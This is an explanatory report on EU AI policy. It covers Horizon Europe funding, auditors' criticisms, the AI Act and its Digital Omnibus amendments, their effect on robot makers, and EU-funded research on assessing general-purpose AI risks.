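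Half of the money was for robotics and industrial automation, and about 4% was for assessing the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. These shares cover only one set of calls in one part of Horizon Europe, so they don't represent the EU's overall priorities. The same deck lists others, such as €50 million from the European Innovation Council for companies and €21 million for generative AI in public administration. The robotics call also asked for "robust and trustworthy" systems, so some of its €85 million may pay for work on safety.

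The grants were also large, at €40 million to €45 million each, so the €85 million budget would fund about two projects. The 2017 robotics call had the same budget, and its research and innovation part alone funded 16. Training large models is expensive, and splitting the money 16 ways might have left no project with enough. But the Commission was relying on experts to choose about two projects in a field that changes every few months, and a bad choice would waste far more money than in 2017. The calls closed on 2 October 2025, so it is too early to judge the results.

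### What the auditors found

The most thorough outside assessment of this approach is a May 2024 special report by the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money. The auditors concluded that the EU had had "little success" in developing its AI ecosystem. Test facilities, shared data and the AI-on-Demand platform had been slow to get going. The Commission had increased research spending but had not attracted much more private money, and had done too little to make sure that anyone used the results.

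In one project on cybersecurity for self-driving cars, the plan for exploiting the results grew from 8 pages in the proposal to 117 in the final version, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). Nothing from the project reached the market. Huet had called such plans "crucial" in 2016. The auditors pointed out that the US National Science Foundation asks for only a short plan.

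They also found that AI projects under Horizon 2020 led to 0.65 patent applications for every €10 million, against 0.87 for the programme as a whole. Patents are an imperfect measure here, because companies often protect software in other ways. But judging by the wider figures, Europe's main weakness still seems to lie outside the laboratory. The OECD ranks the EU second in the world for high-impact AI publications, behind China and slightly ahead of the United States. In 2024, however, American start-ups attracted more than 90% of the world's venture capital for AI and European ones only about €9 billion, a gap that better networks of laboratories can do little to close.

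The European Commission replied that such an ecosystem takes time to build. This was a reasonable point, because the audit covered only the period up to 2022, and the Commission said the hubs and test facilities were not fully operational until March 2024. It accepted four of the auditors' eight requests, agreeing to update its investment targets, monitor its AI plan, follow up on research results, and give small firms a single point of access to EU facilities. It proposed the EDIHs for this last role. It refused to set national investment targets, consider a special fund for small AI companies, label AI spending consistently across the EU budget, or adopt performance targets specific to AI.

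The last two refusals are hard to defend. The auditors calculated that the EU had fallen €600 million short of its €2 billion target for AI in 2021 and 2022, while the Commission said it had committed more than €3 billion in the same period. The two sides were probably counting different things, a confusion that consistent labels would prevent. The Commission argued that labels and targets would burden applicants and that indicators might not suit a fast-moving field. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, did not fully agree. In November 2024 it supported measurable targets as long as they created no extra burden.

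### The envoy's deadline

Jim Hagemann Snabe's blueprint of 30 November 2026 makes the Commission's plea for patience harder to accept. Snabe, the industrial AI envoy, had planned to report in March 2027 but brought his first recommendations forward because AI was advancing so fast. He found Europe "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI but still able to gain a lot from using it, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030.

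In the passage that B.T. quotes, Snabe estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to create momentum and direction if it wants to be a leader in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) makes a stronger claim, presenting this as the time left to draw level. Snabe is also arguing for his own proposals, which include ten initiatives with steps to take within a year, as well as simpler rules and certification for AI models, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The Commission has said only that it will review them.

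Even so, the path on Huet's diagram is slow by this standard. The 2025 call for generative AI in public administration opened in mid-April and closed in October, with winners due in November or December. Seven or eight months therefore pass before any work begins, about half of Snabe's period. An EDIH can move faster because it helps firms with technology that already exists. But if the best available product is American or Chinese, a hub whose only aim is to help its clients will have to recommend it.

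## What does she say about trustworthy AI and the AI Act?

When Huet talks about trust, she is usually explaining one half of "excellence and trust", the Commission's slogan in its February 2020 White Paper on AI. The "ecosystem of excellence" was to speed up the development and use of AI, and the "ecosystem of trust" was to regulate it in proportion to the risk. Huet called the pair "a balanced approach" in her October 2021 slides.

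The reasoning behind the slogan is that people will use AI more readily if rules make it safer. Sioli put this most directly in *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), an interview with the American think tank CSIS, where she called innovation policy and trust policy "two sides of the same coin". She gave no evidence that the rules had made people more willing to use AI, and there could hardly have been any, since most of the rules did not yet apply.

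Huet devotes less and less of her talks to regulation. In October 2021 she spent three slides on the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed that April, and in May 2022 she spent two. Her spring 2025 talk to the ENFIELD network had a subtitle beginning "From Regulation to Investment", but it was nearly all about investment, and the Act was one box on one of its 20 slides.

This doesn't mean she changed her mind. The 2022 audience wanted to know about funding, and the researchers in ENFIELD probably did too. By 2025 the Act was also law, and other units in the AI Office were responsible for enforcing it.

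### The Act as she presented it

Huet's slides on the proposal sort AI into four levels of risk. The Act would ban "unacceptable" uses such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour. High-risk uses, such as recruitment software and medical devices, would be legal if they met certain requirements and passed an assessment before going on sale. Systems that people might mistake for a person, such as chatbots, would have to identify themselves as machines. Everything else would be unrestricted. In 2022 she added subliminal manipulation to the examples of banned uses, and a note that the categories can overlap. For instance, a chatbot that interviews job applicants could be high-risk and also have to identify itself as a machine.

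On a 2021 slide marked "Implications for Robotics", Huet explained that a robot would be classed as high-risk if its AI was a safety component and the robot was the kind of product that an outside body must assess before sale. Her examples were machinery, toys and medical devices.

Suppose a robot arm packs boxes beside warehouse workers, and slows down or stops when a camera and an AI model detect someone close by. The model is a safety component, because the arm may hit someone the model fails to detect. A separate program that only chooses which box to pack next probably isn't one, because a bad choice wastes time but doesn't hurt anyone.

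For the detection model, the duties on Huet's slides would mean roughly the following:

- **Data:** The maker trains and tests the model on examples that represent the people it will meet, including someone crouching or wearing a dark coat in poor light.
- **Records:** The maker documents the design, and the robot logs what it does, so that an investigator can reconstruct an accident.
- **Information:** The warehouse gets instructions that explain, for example, how much light the camera needs.
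- **Human oversight:** Someone can supervise the arm and stop it.
- **Performance:** The model is accurate, copes with unexpected conditions and resists hackers.

The maker would also need a process for managing risks. How strict these requirements are depends on the robot's intended purpose. A detector good enough for a slow arm with a soft gripper might not be good enough for a fast arm that handles blades.

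### How the law has changed

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. These models don't fit the four levels in Huet's early slides, which sort AI by what people use it for, because the same model can write a poem or help plan a cyberattack. The final Act therefore regulates them by their capabilities. All providers must meet transparency requirements, and those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks.

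Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice written by 17 independent experts. More than 25 companies had signed it by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Sioli said that companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and should expect more questions. The European Commission (2026) confirmed in July 2026 that enforcement of these rules would start on 2 August.

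The high-risk rules have gone the other way. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them just before the largest group was due to apply. In December 2026 the timetable looks like this:

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged, enforced from August 2026 |
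| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, which is much easier than showing compliance from the legal text alone. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Omnibus also simplifies the paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*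 (2026).

For the robot arm, another change matters more than the date. The Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from one section of an annex to another. As a result, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machines, so a manufacturer should not need a separate assessment under the Act. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lawmakers moved it because applying both laws together might lead to overlaps.

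The maker of the arm will instead have to follow the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. *Physical AI*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the regulation has explicit requirements for self-learning functions, cybersecurity and robots that work with people. The Commission can also add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) says these additions must reflect the AI Act's main duties. The requirements listed on Huet's slides could therefore apply to warehouse robots again through the Machinery Regulation, but how many of them, and when, depends on the Commission.

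This applies to machinery, not to every robot. The European Commission's current page on the law, *AI Act*, still gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of high risk. Robot makers also have other laws to consider. CMS counts seven areas of law that can now apply to a single robot, including data protection and product liability.

### Research on trustworthy AI

Huet's unit contributes to trust mainly by paying for research. In 2021 she presented a group of funding topics called "Leadership in AI based on trust". They included making AI verifiably robust and transparent, reducing gender, racial and other biases, and using AI against disinformation. Several of these match duties in the Act, which makes sense because a company can't prove its system is robust or fair until someone has worked out how to measure it.

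The research topics match the Act's requirement for human oversight less closely. The aim of a 2022 topic, "AI for human empowerment", was for people and AI systems to understand each other's abilities and make decisions together. That could produce better tools for supervisors, but the Act mainly requires that a person can watch a system and step in. One of the 2021 robotics topics aimed for robots that need less supervision. This is compatible with oversight if a person can still stop the robot, but people who rarely need to intervene are less likely to be paying attention when they have to.

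HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) gives six examples of what such funding supports. HaDEA is the EU agency that manages many of the grants, and the six projects come from the same part of Horizon Europe as Huet's topics. TRUMAN works on protecting AI systems from attacks on their security, privacy and fairness. FAITH is building a method for assessing trustworthiness and will try it in seven fields, including robotics. AIXPERT aims to make different kinds of AI model explainable in a consistent way, with recruitment as one of its test cases.

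Another of the six, TURING, develops generative AI that models physical systems such as turbulence and weather. It includes work on uncertainty, but this is hard to distinguish from ordinary good science. The label "trustworthy" is so broad that the amount spent under it would be a poor measure of how much work was being done on dangerous failures.

### The €7 million call

Huet's ENFIELD slides include a €7 million funding call on assessing general-purpose models, which comes closer than the other calls listed to addressing the risks of advanced AI. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* has the full text.

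Applicants could work on forecasting "emergent" capabilities, which are skills that appear in a model without anyone planning them. They could also assess whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or study the mechanisms inside a model that produce new capabilities. Projects had to create example tests and make them available to AI companies and policymakers. The Commission also wanted the results to help the AI Office evaluate models when it enforces the Act.

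Of 28 proposals, 20 passed the quality threshold. Funding all 20 would have taken about €75 million, more than ten times the budget. The Commission funded two and put one on a reserve list. Seven proposals scored at least 14 out of 15, so most of the best ones got nothing. Other topics in the same round were just as oversubscribed, but the Commission could have spent several times as much on this topic without lowering its standards.

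One winner is KnoWare, led by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. No public record of the other was found. According to SINTEF's *KnoWare*, the project has 13 partners from nine countries and runs from 2026 to 2029. Its main idea is "prefiguration", meaning that a capability leaves detectable traces before it is complete. If a test gives credit only for finishing all ten steps of a task, a model that improves from four steps to nine still scores zero, and the next version seems to gain the skill suddenly. KnoWare plans to detect this gradual improvement by combining methods from psychological testing with tools that explain a model's behaviour.

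According to CORDIS, the project also aims to measure whether a new capability is "aligned with human intent" and to track how quickly models become too capable for its tests. These aims are sensible but have not yet been achieved. The timing is also awkward, because the AI Office has had to enforce the rules for advanced models since August 2026, while KnoWare won't finish until 2029. American companies, which make most of the leading models, were not eligible to join the consortia directly, so the researchers may have to test those models from outside.

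Besides these grants, the AI Office has hired a group of organisations to help it assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

No statement by Huet was found on loss of control, alignment or catastrophic risk. The call text mentions "alignment with human values" and weapons, but it is a Commission document, not a statement by her. Her slides on the Act cover more familiar harms, such as biased data, insecure systems and unsafe products.

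### Testing a robot and getting legal advice

Two easily confused kinds of EU-backed scheme help companies before they sell an AI product. One, the Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF), tests the technology. Huet's examples in 2021 included a smart hospital, an experimental farm and a road corridor for automated driving. The facilities were to be open to any company in Europe.

In a regulatory sandbox, a developer works on a system under the supervision of a regulator, who explains what the law requires. The maker of the warehouse arm could use a TEF to test whether the camera notices a crouching worker in poor light, and a sandbox to ask whether its test results and documentation would satisfy the Act, though neither would give it permission to sell the robot.

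In 2021 Huet planned five TEFs. Four were for sectors, which she named the next year as healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. The fifth was for "edge AI", which runs on the device itself instead of in a distant data centre. The facilities are now running, but no combined figures were found for the products they have tested. Bracy reported that at a Commission summit in November 2026, Sioli called for more access to testing facilities, so demand is apparently not met, at least in robotics.

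The idea of sandboxes predates the Act. In another slide deck, from about 2021, Huet listed them among the trends in national AI strategies, along with ethics oversight bodies and certificates for AI. Every member state must now have at least one sandbox running by August 2027. No reliable count of those already open was found.

The change to machinery law makes sandboxes less useful for robots, at least for now. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, the articles on sandboxes apply to high-risk AI in machinery only so far as machinery law includes the high-risk requirements. Until the Commission adds them, the maker of the arm may have a place to test it but no right to this kind of legal help.

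### Too heavy or too weak?

Robotics associations objected to the Act while it was still a proposal. In Robotics 24/7's *Robotics Leaders Ask Policymakers to Reconsider EU AI Act*, four organisations, including the International Federation of Robotics, argued that compulsory outside certification would slow innovation and harm small firms most. They wanted to let manufacturers declare their own machines safe and to limit the Act to essential risks to human rights. Esben Østergaard, founder of the robot maker Universal Robots, compared the rules to running a race with a 10 kg backpack.

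Their best argument was about enforcement. Østergaard said that many devices already on sale in Europe break existing safety law, and a new law does little about sellers who ignore the old one. But Østergaard also said that safety systems need predictability, which neural networks can't provide. That is a good reason to have someone other than the manufacturer check a robot that relies on a neural network to avoid hitting people.

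No reply from Huet to the associations was found. Sioli gave the Commission's general answer in 2025. She estimated that about 90% of the AI market is unregulated, and pointed out that the Act exempts research and development. She also said that most companies with high-risk systems assess themselves, and that one European law is simpler than 27 national ones. This is a fair defence of the Act as a whole, but it doesn't help robot makers much, because their safety systems were in the regulated part of the market and the rule they disliked most required an outside assessor.

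The Omnibus has since given them much of what they wanted by no longer applying the Act directly to machinery. Critics attribute this to lobbying. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reported complaints that the Commission had made Jim Hagemann Snabe its industrial AI envoy weeks after Siemens, the company he chairs, helped to weaken the Act.

Others think the law has barely changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act is too demanding. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly provide more time. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that lawmakers reversed nothing already in force and added new bans.

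Raposo is mostly right about uses such as recruitment. The requirements there are largely intact, and a delay was reasonable because almost no standards were ready, though job applicants will have to wait until December 2027 for the protection. The critics have a better case on machinery, where the Act's direct duties are gone and the Commission has the power to write their replacement but has not yet done so.
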